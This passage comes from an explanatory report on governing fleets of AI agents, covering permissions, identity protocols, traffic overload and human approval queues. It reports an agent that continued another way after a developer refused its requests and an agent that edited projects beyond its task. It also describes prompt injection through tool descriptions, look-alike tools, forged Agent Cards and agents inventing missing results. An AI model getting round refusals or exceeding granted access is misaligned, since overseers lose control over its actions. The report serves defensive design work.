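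Permission rules are harder to write than to enforce. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. When participants could set standing rules, they set most of them to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made its request. An organisation therefore probably can't just leave each employee to write the policy for their own agent.

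**Separating reading from deleting** means that an agent can look things up with one set of permissions but needs another identity, or a person, to make dangerous changes. In ISACA's example, an agent can prepare bank transfers and reconcile invoices, but can't add suppliers, change account numbers, approve payments or release money. Somebody else then has to finish the job. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads every plan and types the commands himself, which loses much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

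He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control and restores a copy of the database every night to check that it works, which takes 20 to 30 minutes and some paid storage. He has switched on deletion protection, but points out that a command can switch it off. An agent allowed to run that command could remove the protection and then delete the database.

Delaying deletions for two days, as Railway now does, requires little beyond the extra storage. It probably prevents more damage for the money than any of the other measures. It doesn't prevent disclosure, though, so permission to read a table of customer records can be as dangerous as permission to delete it.

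### What organisations and developers allow in practice

Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Zorz reports that 70% now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. An investigation after an incident could therefore find gaps in the record at about half of these organisations. About a quarter said an agent or AI tool had connected to a system without security approval, and a similar share said AI had reached data it should not have.

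Survey respondents seem to support narrow access more than they practise it. Lagonsin reports that 69% thought limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only 25% named a defined list of permitted actions among their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Since each respondent could name only two, some of the other 75% may well keep such a list too. Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to each other, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies should restrict access more.

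The EMA survey supports the same conclusion and has the same commercial interest behind it. It found that 94% of leaders were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% said they provision agents with least privilege. Most of the confident leaders therefore can't have based their confidence on having limited their agents' access.

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 developers who grant permissions day to day. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. The developers drew sensible distinctions between kinds of access. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81% were more willing when the access had clear limits. For deleting files, 69% were less willing to grant access and 23% would never grant it. More than half would never grant administrator rights (56%) or access to sensitive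 data (62%).

These findings rest on what volunteers said they would do, and the researchers recruited them largely through professional contacts and social media. Their reported habits are less reassuring, since only 48% said they read permission requests carefully and 21% said they approve them by default, partly because the requests tire them out. The developers also lack suitable settings, and 56% wanted finer control over permissions and resources. Salerno and colleagues note that agents rely on the permission systems of ordinary operating systems, which weren't designed for such fine distinctions.

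Some problems arose within permissions that developers had knowingly granted. One developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too. Another developer refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action, so that refusing access to a password file also rules out other ways of getting the password.

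Restricting access to one folder would have solved the workspace problem. A cap on the size of each refund would limit the loss from the refund agent, but no permission can restrict the agent to justified refunds.

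## Protocols and what an agent's request tells the receiver

When the refund agent asks the shop's payment system to return 45 euros, the payment system has little information beyond the request itself. If a clerk made the same request, colleagues would know who the clerk was and whom to call if something looked odd. With fifty agents and any number of subagents, the receiver depends on the information that the protocol, the agreed format for requests and answers, allows a request to include.

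### The refund as a message

Suppose the agent reaches the payment system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard behind the 177,000 tools that Stein counted. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out how a call works. The software around the model, known as the client, first asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the details the tool needs. It may add annotations, such as a hint that the tool only reads data. The model picks a tool from this list, and the client sends the call. For the kettle it would look roughly like this, with some fields shortened or left out:

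```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{"id": 5, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "issue_refund",
   "arguments": {"order": "K-1042", "amount_eur": 45},
   "_meta": {"protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
             "clientCapabilities": {},
             "clientInfo": {"name": "shop-support", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

The server returns a result or an error. If the amount is higher than the price of the order, for example, the error goes back to the model, which can correct the figure and try again. The server can also request input first, such as a confirmation from the user, and the client then repeats the call with that input attached.

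Only the "clientInfo" part of the body identifies the caller. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the client reports this name itself, nothing in the protocol verifies it, and developers should not rely on it for security decisions. The name is also optional, and MCP PHP SDK's *RequestMeta*, the documentation for a toolkit for building servers, adds that a server must not refuse a request that omits it. Even an accurate name identifies a program rather than an individual agent, so all fifty refund agents would send "shop-support".

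The message has no standard field for the customer, the reason for the refund or the person responsible for the agent. A developer could add a "reason" field to the tool's schema, but the model would fill it in, and if it had misread the complaint, it would presumably still give a plausible reason. The sender can also attach a tracing number that links all the calls in one job. This helps an investigator afterwards, but proves nothing about the sender.

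### What OAuth adds

The "Authorization" line is the part that the payment system can check. It carries a token obtained through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to their account in another without handing over the password. MCP makes authorisation optional. Where a remote server uses it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the following steps:

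1. The client sends a request without a token and the server refuses it. The refusal points to an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and usually lists the permissions needed. OAuth calls these scopes, and one might be "refunds:write".
2. The client opens a browser window, where a person logs in and approves the scopes.
3. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The client exchanges it for an access token meant for that one MCP server, and sometimes also for a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens later.
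4. The client attaches the access token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server, and that it covers the action.

The payment system can usually use the token to find out whose account approved the access, which application received it and what the scopes are. The token doesn't show which of the fifty agents is calling. "Bearer" means anyone who holds the token can use it. The scope lets the caller pay refunds in general, and someone may have approved it months before the kettle broke.

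The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap acknowledges that MCP authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", while the caller is increasingly a cloud program acting for a user who isn't there. An agent triggered by an email at 3 a.m. can't ask anyone to log in. According to the roadmap, existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens instead. A pasted key identifies, at best, the account that obtained it.

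### Other agents, websites and payments

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, lets one agent give a job to another, possibly at a different company. The refund agent might ask the courier's agent what happened to the parcel. It would first fetch that agent's Agent Card, a file listing the agent's name, provider, skills, address and login requirements. The provider can sign the card. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a valid signature shows that the card has not been altered, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

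The card describes the agent that receives the job, so the courier learns nothing about the shop from it. The courier's agent has to rely on whatever credential arrives with the request. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that this credential may belong to a coordinating service while the job is for one of its customers. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that works on agent identity, notes that A2A leaves much of authorisation to developers and that a task carries no declared intent. Adoption also looks limited. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish an Agent Card, of which ten publish one that a client following the standard can read.

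Web Bot Auth lets ordinary websites check which operator runs a visiting agent. The operator creates a pair of keys, publishes the public key at its own web address and signs each request with the private one. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. Because the signature covers the website's address and an expiry time, someone who steals it can't use it on another site or after it expires. The site can complain to the operator about an agent, but the signature doesn't identify the user or show what the agent intends to do.

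Robots.txt carries information in the opposite direction, from the website to the visitor. It is a text file that lists the pages a website would like automated visitors to avoid, and the convention dates from 1994. A crawler looks for its own name in the file and follows the rules given there, if its operator chooses to. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formally standardized the convention in 2022 and stated that its rules are not a form of access control. Google's tools that fetch a page at a user's request generally ignore the file, so an agent acting for a user may never consult it.

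Payment protocols carry more of the missing information. In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google published in September 2025, the buyer signs a "mandate". This covers the exact basket and price if the buyer is present, or conditions set in advance if the buyer will be away, such as a description of the goods, a price limit and an expiry date. The seller and the payment company can check the signature and keep it as evidence of what the buyer agreed to, though a misled agent can still buy the wrong item within the price limit. Ghumare notes that payment authorisation is handled separately from A2A, so two agents that can exchange jobs can't necessarily pay each other.

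| Protocol | Which agent? | For whom? | With what authority? | For what purpose? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP with OAuth | Self-reported program name; usually a registered application | Usually the account that approved access | Scopes | Only the tool and its details | No standard field |
| A2A | Depends on the caller's credential | Depends on the credential | Largely left to developers | Text of the job; no declared intent | Card names the receiver's provider, not the sender's |
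| Web Bot Auth | The operator, verified by signature | Not given | Not given | Not given | The operator that published the key |
| robots.txt | Self-reported crawler name | Not given | None; the site states its wishes | Not given | Not given |
| AP2 | Depends on the implementation | The buyer, verified by signature | Conditions the buyer signed | The purchase described | Signed record for disputes; contracts decide liability |

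As normally used, none of these protocols identifies which of fifty copies of an agent sent a request. An organisation can do this for its own agents by giving each copy a separate key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend keeping a register of these keys and refusing any key that isn't on it. But the courier can't consult the shop's register, so the method works only within the shop unless the two firms make an arrangement.

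### Weaknesses that grow with volume

**Tool descriptions.** The model chooses a tool largely by its description, which the server's owner wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard format without sales language. A description can also contain hidden instructions to the model, a form of prompt injection. Under the MCP specification, clients must treat a tool's annotations, such as a "read-only" label, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

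A server may change its list at any time, so a person who checks the descriptions at installation sees only the current version. In the specification's example, a client may treat the list as fresh for five minutes. With that setting, fifty agents could fetch the list 4,800 times in an eight-hour night, and a malicious change would reach all of them within about five minutes. The shop can have its software compare each new list with an approved copy and stop if they differ, but the software would also stop for every harmless correction, and someone would have to approve the new version.

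**Look-alike tools.** Tool names only have to be unique within one server. If an agent connects to two servers that both offer a tool called "search", the client has to tell them apart, and it can't safely rely on the servers' names because those needn't be unique either. Attackers can exploit this by publishing a tool under a legitimate or similar name, which the agencies call squatting. Ghumare describes the A2A equivalent, a forged Agent Card that copies a trusted one and changes only the address. Models can also pick the wrong tool without an attacker, since they tend to choose worse as the list of tools grows, according to the maintainers' roadmap announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

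When a refund agent starts a subagent, the easiest way to give it access is to hand over its own token. The subagent can then pay refunds, even though it only needs to read orders. If three hundred subagents hold copies of the token, an attacker has to trick only one of them. The payment system also can't identify which subagent is calling, as with a shared service account.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to reject tokens issued for other servers. It also forbids a server to forward a client's token to another service; the server must get a separate token for that service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) explains that forwarded tokens can bypass traffic limits and monitoring, and leave a server unable to tell its clients apart. These rules restrict where a token works but not who holds it, so three hundred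 subagents can use their parent agent's token at the server it was issued for and pass every check.

OAuth already has a remedy called token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020. An agent trades its token for a new one with fewer scopes, and the new token can name both the user and the agent acting for them. It can also list earlier agents in the chain, but the standard forbids servers from basing access decisions on those entries. Token exchange also requires somebody to run the service that issues the tokens. A2A agents can ask for a missing credential mid-task and pass the request up the chain. Ghumare warns that if the credential comes back inside the messages, every agent along the way can read it, so it should travel by a separate channel.

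Until July, an MCP server could open a session with a client and recognise later requests by a session ID. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that some designs relied on the session to establish who was calling, for whom and with what authority. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the new version removes sessions, so every request has to be self-contained. This makes MCP easier to run at scale, since any copy of a server can answer any request. A gateway can read the tool's name in the `Mcp-Name` header and count or block calls to it without reading the rest of the message.

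Old access can also persist through handles. A server that needs to remember a shopping basket or a half-finished database change now issues a handle, an identifier that the model sends back with later calls and that lasts beyond the connection. The server should check on each use that the caller has a right to the handle, but if the server has no login, anyone who has the handle can use it.

Scopes also accumulate. Suppose an agent starts with permission to read orders, later needs to pay refunds, and then needs to export a customer's file once. Each time, under the specification, the client asks for the new scope together with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other work. The agent ends up with a token for all three. This saves the user from approving the same scopes again, but unless the authorisation server or the client's developer trims the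 set, the agent keeps the export permission after the export is done.

### How many agents identify themselves

Arkose Labs, a company that sells software for detecting bots and fraud, reported that 97.7% of legitimate AI agent sessions in its data for July to September 2026 disclosed no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). At that rate, a bank or shop that turned away every agent without a verified identity would refuse nearly all legitimate agent sessions.

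The data come from Arkose's own customers in banking, gaming, technology and travel, and the company decided which sessions counted as legitimate. It classed 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate. Agents that passed for people wouldn't appear in the data, and including them would raise the 97.7% figure. Arkose also has a commercial interest in the result, because websites that can't rely on declared identity have more reason to buy software that classifies visitors by their behaviour.

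A few products can also change the figure substantially. Sessions from Muse, Meta's personal agent, rose more than thirtyfold in September, and Muse appears on networks as an ordinary Chrome browser. If Meta started to sign Muse's requests, the share without a verified identity could drop within weeks. The figure is therefore good evidence that few agents identified themselves to these websites in the third quarter, but it is a poor guide to agents in general or to next year.

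Arkose also found that 96.8% of sessions from another agent, Instinct, looked medium or high risk because Instinct used techniques common among attackers. But Arkose linked no session from either Instinct or Muse to an attack. A website that blocked every session that looked risky would therefore have turned away nearly all Instinct sessions without stopping any known attack.

### Where standards work stands

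Most of the pieces for identifying agents exist, but developers haven't yet agreed on one way to combine them. The MCP maintainers plan a working group on agent identity, which was still forming when they updated their roadmap on 16 November 2026. They have moved the next release of the specification from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and describe the roadmap as current thinking rather than a commitment.

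The group is to finish the MCP specification for "proof of possession", which requires a client to prove that it holds a secret key as well as the token, so that a copied token is useless by itself. It will also work on letting a cloud platform confirm the identity of the programs that run on it, and letting a company's login system confirm an employee's identity to another firm's authorisation server. The IETF's draft for the second of these methods reached version 4 on 21 May 2026, according to *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026). The maintainers are also discussing a way to show whether a person is present.

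An IETF working group formed in 2025 is developing Web Bot Auth. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. The same month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to agents. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, so their effect will depend on whether buyers and regulators require them. Organisations deploying agents this winter have to design their own delegation arrangements and expect to replace parts of them.

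### The case against identifying agents

People can read much of the web without giving their name. A pharmacy, a job board and a newspaper could compare their logs and recognise the same person if every agent carried a lasting identifier tied to its user. An agent may visit hundreds of pages for one errand, so the record would be far more detailed than the one most people leave with a browser.

Identification could also entrench large companies. Website owners deciding which signatures to accept will probably start with the operators they have heard of. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home can create a key in seconds, but site owners won't trust a key from an unknown address. The few companies that filter traffic for large parts of the web could end up deciding which agents can reach those sites.

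Supporters of Web Bot Auth can reply that it identifies the operator, not the user. If a million people use the same company's agent, its signature doesn't distinguish between them. This protection is weakest for people who run their own agents at home, because a key with only one user identifies that user. These small operators also get less trust.

Anonymous credentials could help with the privacy problem. Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, lets a visitor show that a trusted issuer has vouched for them without letting the website link the visit to earlier ones. Websites still have to choose which issuers to trust, so the advantage may shift from large agent operators to large issuers.

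How much privacy is lost by identifying an agent depends on what the agent is doing. An agent that pays a bill or changes an order usually acts through an account, so the company already knows the customer and learns little more from knowing which agent is calling. Identification takes away much more privacy when an agent is reading public pages, where one unidentified reader usually does little harm. It seems reasonable to require verified identity for payments and account changes, and to leave ordinary reading anonymous, with traffic limits to deal with excessive use. A verified identity would still not show that an agent is safe, since a hijacked agent signs its requests with the same valid key as before.

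## Traffic and how agents overload the systems they call

An agent with a valid key and harmless instructions can bring down the system it calls by sending more requests than that system can answer. One person working by hand can hardly do this, because they send one request at a time and stop when the screen freezes. The person instructing an agent usually doesn't see how many requests it sends.

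### How one instruction becomes thousands of requests

Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to find out whether the courier damaged the three hundred kettles. The agent starts three hundred subagents, and each asks the courier's system for a damage record, which takes ten minutes to prepare. If each subagent checks every ten seconds whether its record is ready, the courier receives 18,000 requests for three hundred records. Programmers call this polling. Checking once a minute would cut the total to 3,000. The courier could avoid polling by sending each record when it is ready, but both companies would have to build software for that.

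Agents also send many requests before they do any work. DataDome, which sells software for managing bots and agents, reports in *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) that about 79% of MCP requests to its customers only opened a connection or listed what a server offered. The July version of MCP, which removed sessions, may have cut some of this overhead.

A planning fault can make agents send requests indefinitely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical system whose agents repeatedly replan and hand each other vaguely defined subtasks until the extra tool calls strain the system's resources. Some calls then fail, and agents invent the missing results, which other agents accept as true. The scenario shows how a traffic problem could lead to wrong answers, though it isn't evidence that such loops are common.

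### Three attempts at each of four layers

Software often retries a failed request because many faults are brief. If one call in ten fails at random, three attempts reduce the failure rate to one in a thousand. Retries become a problem when several programs in a chain all make them.

Suppose a refund passes from the agent's software to an MCP server, then to the payment system, then to an accounts service, which calls a database. Each of the four programs that make calls tries three times before reporting a failure. If the database is down, the accounts service calls it three times for every request it receives, the payment system calls the accounts service three times for every request it receives, and so on up the chain. One refund therefore sends 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls to the database. Fifty agents attempting one refund each send 4,050.

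If the database still answers some calls, and each call fails independently with probability f, the average number of calls per refund is (1 − f⁸¹) / (1 − f).

| Share of database calls that fail | Average calls per refund |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 56 |
| 100% | 81 |

Retries add little load when faults are rare, but a lot when the database is least able to handle it. Letting only one of the four programs retry would limit the total to three calls. However, this requires agreement among teams that may not know each other's settings, and the model can still exceed the limit by retrying the whole refund after an error.

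A retry can also repeat an action that succeeded. If the payment system pays the 45 euros but its confirmation arrives too late, the agent's software records a failure and sends the request again. The payment system can prevent a second payment by requiring a unique reference for each refund and ignoring references it has already paid, but an agent that starts over may create a new reference for the same refund. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) describes a database fault that delayed status updates for its Copilot coding agent, although the tasks finished. A customer who mistook a delayed update for a failed task could have ordered the same work twice.

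### Why an overload outlasts its cause

Suppose the courier's system can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 90. A burst of 110 a second for 50 seconds leaves 500 requests waiting, so each new one takes five seconds to answer. If callers give up after five seconds and send the request again, the system keeps processing the abandoned requests while the repeats join the queue. If callers make up to three attempts per request, the system can receive up to 270 requests a second even after new demand falls back to 90. As long as every request takes three attempts, the queue can't shrink until new demand drops below about 33 a second.

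GitHub had a similar failure on 17 August 2026, which lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) explains that traffic reached a new peak and a component in one data centre failed to scale with it. A fault in client software then sharply increased retries to an internal login service. Engineers restored most services by shutting down the saturated equipment and blocking the requests that triggered the retries, then gradually let the remaining traffic back in. StatusCake's *What Broke GitHub on August 17* (2026) puts the peak error rate at around 20% for web traffic and calls from other programs.

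Retries also prolonged an outage on 6 August. A routine update had briefly reduced the capacity of GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for developers. During the recovery, machines kept retrying jobs that were no longer valid, which added to the backlog. On 26 August, a burst of events overloaded a database already near its limit. GitHub had no automatic circuit breaker to reduce the load, so staff set limits by hand. The first limits were slightly too high to protect the database.

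### How far agents were responsible

GitHub links agents more clearly to its growth than to its outages. In its availability report for May, GitHub (2026) describes traffic growth as "driven in large part by AI-assisted and agentic development workflows". In a post on its availability, GitHub says this growth accelerated in the second half of December 2025. The company had started work on a tenfold increase in capacity in October, and by February it was designing for a thirtyfold increase.

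Monthly commits (saved sets of code changes) on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by the time of the August outages. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, writes that this growth explains the pressure but "does not excuse these outages". GitHub does not name agents as a cause in either of its August accounts.

Most likely, agents helped use up GitHub's spare capacity, and a software update or a busy afternoon was then enough to cause an outage. GitHub's posts don't separate agents' requests from people's, so they don't show how many came from agents. The company also has some interest in pointing to demand rather than its own planning, although Fedorov accepts the blame for failing to add capacity in time.

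### Limits on requests, and what they miss

The usual defence is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a caller may make in a given time. Many systems implement it as a token bucket. (These tokens are simple counters and have nothing to do with login tokens.) The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a second. Each request uses one, and a caller with an empty bucket has to wait. In t seconds, a caller can make at most

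b + r·t

requests. With b = 100 and r = 12, the refund fleet could send 100 requests at once, but no more than 820 in a minute. Its normal ten calls a second fit comfortably within the limit.

Over an eight-hour night, the same limit allows about 345,700 calls, and every refund among them could be wrong. Rate limits protect the receiver's capacity much better than they protect the shop's money, and they wouldn't have stopped the single call that deleted PocketOS's data. They also count requests rather than the work each one requires, so fetching one order uses as much of the allowance as searching ten years of orders, unless the operator deducts more tokens for heavier requests.

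Callers can reduce the load by waiting longer after each failure, for instance one second, then two, four and eight. But if fifty agents fail together and follow the same schedule, they all retry together. If each picks a random wait of up to eight seconds, about six retry each second. The software only waits if it detects the failure. On 5 May, GitHub's systems hit an internal rate limit while creating virtual machines, but the error code they received didn't trigger the waiting rule. About 8,500 requests for Copilot code reviews timed out.

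After the August outages, GitHub began applying retry limits and retry budgets across its internal services. A retry budget caps retries as a share of normal traffic. If each of the four layers in the refund example can add at most 10%, the load on the database can rise to at most about 1.5 times normal (1.1⁴), instead of 81 times.

**A cap on simultaneous work** limits how many unanswered requests a caller may have at once. With a cap of 20, a caller can send 40 requests a second when each answer takes half a second, but only four a second when each takes five seconds. Traffic therefore falls when the receiver slows down, which doesn't happen with a fixed rate limit.

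Caps can cause failures too. If fifty agents fill all fifty available places and each waits for a subagent, no subagent can start and no job can finish. The component that failed to scale on 17 August had reached its cap on simultaneous requests. Rate limits can also slow recovery from an outage, as they did on 6 August, when GitHub's staff had to raise internal limits.

### One customer with thousands of agents

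A per-agent rate limit doesn't cap a customer's total traffic. If each agent is limited to 60 requests a minute, a customer with 5,000 agents can still send 5,000 requests a second, and can send more by starting more agents.

A limit per customer removes that advantage. But one runaway agent can then use up the allowance it shares with the customer's other 4,999 agents, and with the customer's employees if they use the same account. Limits per network address are a poor substitute. Pogorelec reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) that 99.3% of a sample of requests from Meta's agent Muse came from cloud and content-delivery networks. A strict limit on those networks could restrict many unrelated customers at once.

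An operator can limit the traffic from each agent, which contains the effects of a faulty one, and also limit the combined traffic from each customer's agents. It also needs a limit on total traffic, because a thousand customers can each stay within their allowance and together exceed the system's capacity. The limit per customer works only if the operator can tell whose agents are calling, and most protocols don't reliably provide that information.

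### Runaway bills and deliberate exhaustion

A system with plenty of capacity may keep answering a runaway agent, and the agent's owner may not notice until the bill arrives. AI companies commonly charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and a simple agent rereads the whole record of its work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 words, an agent that finishes in 100 steps reads about 5 million words. One that gets stuck and takes 1,000 steps reads about 500 million, so ten times as many steps cost nearly a hundred times as much. Discounts for repeated text and software that shortens the record can reduce the difference considerably.

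A spending budget stops the work when its cost reaches a set amount. The budget has to cover the whole job, since three hundred subagents with 5 euros each can spend 1,500 euros. The software also has to reserve the cost of each call before making it. Otherwise, fifty agents can check the budget at once, find the same 5 euros left, and each spend them. A budget that runs out halfway through a job may leave refunds paid and tickets still open, so the shop needs a way to resume or clean up unfinished jobs.

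Attackers can run up these costs on purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of "sponge attacks", which consume computing power, memory or calls until a system has none left. Akamai's *Securing the Agentic Storefront* (2026) describes "token freeloading", in which outsiders send their own heavy workloads through a retailer's public AI service. The retailer pays for the computing, and its customers get slower answers.

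A spending cap limits the loss, but it also lets an attacker shut down the service by using up the budget. Separate budgets for each customer make this harder, unless the attacker can easily open more accounts.

### How much agent traffic websites receive

Much of the public data on agent traffic comes from companies that sell protection against unwanted bots. Pogorelec reports that AI agent traffic on the network of one such company, DataDome, rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 25 billion requests. DataDome sees the traffic of more than 400 enterprises, and it counts crawlers as agents. Two Meta crawlers, which collect web pages for training models and answering questions, made 49.7% of the requests.

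Agentic browsers, which can fill in forms and buy things, made 58.2 million requests in September, nearly five times as many as in August. That was still only about 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average for all AI traffic, so the overall figure is a poor measure of traffic from agents that take actions.

Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, found a similar mix in the second half of 2025. On shopping, travel and hospitality sites, training crawlers produced 71% of AI bot activity, and what Akamai classifies as AI agents produced less than 0.5%. AI bots were a small fraction of the bot traffic on its network.

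Some of Akamai's figures have changed meaning in later announcements. According to Akamai's press release *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026), AI bots make up 47.9% of all commerce traffic, but the underlying report gives 48% as the share of AI bot traffic that went to commerce sites. Muncaster's *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats* (2026) reports a 300% rise in bot traffic, but Akamai's *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) applies that figure only to AI bots. Total bot activity on commerce sites rose by 19% in 2025.

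HUMAN Security, another seller of bot protection, measured 2.6 times as much agent traffic in October 2026 as in September, and about eight times as much as in August. Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September, sent 59% of the October requests, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). In May, HUMAN had recorded declines for the two largest agents at the time (PPC Land, 2026). One product launch can therefore invalidate a capacity plan based on the previous quarter.

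These figures don't cover the whole web, because each vendor sees only its own customers' traffic. The industry also has no standard way to measure bot traffic, as an analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Fortune (2026).

Automated traffic doesn't necessarily fill quiet hours. Akamai found that bot activity on commerce sites falls at weekends, and in DataDome's data, Muse's traffic follows the same daily pattern as human traffic. Agents that follow their users' hours add to the daily peak, when systems have the least spare capacity.

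### Blocking agents also blocks customers

A website that is short of capacity could lose sales by refusing all agents, because some of them are shopping for someone. In HUMAN's October data, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached checkout, although Rijo notes that checkout requests roughly doubled in a month. Checkout figures probably understate agents' value to a shop, because a person may let an agent compare products and then make the purchase themselves.

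Fingerprint, which sells technology for recognising devices, surveyed 300 leaders of US financial companies. Losing customers by blocking legitimate assistants was the main fear for 40% of them (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*). But 79% had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers, so letting in every bot that uses a familiar name is risky too. Most of Akamai's commerce customers put off deciding which bots to block. They monitored more than 90% of AI bot activity without intervening, and let about three quarters of the rest through without restriction.

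Site operators can treat crawlers differently from agents that act for a customer. In the second quarter, Meta's two crawlers made 9.1 billion requests to sites on DataDome's network and sent almost no visitors back. At least 80% of visits from AI services came from ChatGPT. A shop that blocked Meta's crawlers by name would lose few visitors today, though Akamai warns that blocking training crawlers broadly may make a shop less visible in AI recommendations. Blocking by name doesn't work on agents that use an ordinary browser and don't identify themselves.

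Slowing down agents that may bring customers is usually better than refusing them. A site can serve stored copies of its product pages, reserve capacity for payments, and tell agents how long to wait before trying again. DataDome sells a virtual waiting room that manages queues of people and agents. Delaying an agent only works if it waits. If its software treats the delay as a failure, it may resend the request and add to the load, or buy from another shop.

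## Human approval when requests outnumber reviewers

Requests can overload the person who approves an agent's actions at a far lower rate than they would overload a server. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026 asked users to approve actions as the agent worked. They rate this as strong protection but a heavy burden on the user. A single instruction to rework a login module can set off dozens of approval prompts.

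### The reviewer as a queue

Suppose requests arrive at a rate of λ an hour and a reviewer can decide μ an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from request to decision is

1 / (μ − λ).

For a reviewer who can decide 60 requests an hour, this gives:

| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes |
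| 58 | 97% | 30 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |
| 60 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Delays build up even when a reviewer has spare capacity on average, because requests arrive in bunches and the reviewer can't use idle time from a quiet spell during a busy one. If 70 requests arrive each hour and the reviewer can handle only 60, the backlog grows by ten an hour and reaches about 80 after an eight-hour night.

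The formula holds for one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that are mostly short with a few long ones. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version, in which the mean wait before a review begins is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review time.

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, and c² measures how much review times vary. The simple formula corresponds to c² = 1. If a few difficult cases raise c² to 3, the mean time to a decision at 50 requests an hour rises from 6 minutes to 11, even though the average review still takes one minute.

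The shop's fifty refund agents issue about 41,000 refunds a night, or 5,100 an hour. Checking every one, at about a minute each, would take at least 86 reviewers. If one refund in a hundred is large enough to need approval, about 51 requests arrive each hour, and a single reviewer can handle them, with an average of seven minutes between request and decision. If the number of refunds then grows by a fifth, about 62 requests arrive each hour and the reviewer can no longer keep up, even though the approval rule hasn't changed.

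When a reviewer is near capacity, adding a second one greatly shortens the wait for a decision. At 58 requests an hour, the mean time falls from 30 minutes to about 80 seconds. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, concludes that an organisation has to decide together which actions need approval and how many reviewers to employ.

If every agent stops work while it waits for approval, fifty agents can never have more than fifty requests in the queue. The fleet then works at the reviewer's pace, which removes much of the reason for using agents. Agents that start another ticket while they wait can keep adding to the queue.

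### Keeping up by reading less

Reviewers can also raise μ by spending less time on each request. If 120 requests arrive per hour, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each falls behind, while one who spends 20 seconds decides each request within a minute of its arrival, on average. A manager who looks only at waiting times would prefer the second reviewer.

A reviewer doesn't have to be lazy to do this. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a rational reviewer checks an AI's work only if the probability of an error is above

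θ / (κK),

where θ is the cost of the delay that an extra unit of review time causes, κ is how quickly review reduces the risk, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer lets more work through unchecked. In one of their numerical examples, risky work becomes more common and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore checks less of the moderately risky work just as the work gets riskier. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning needs only a reviewer who cares about delay.

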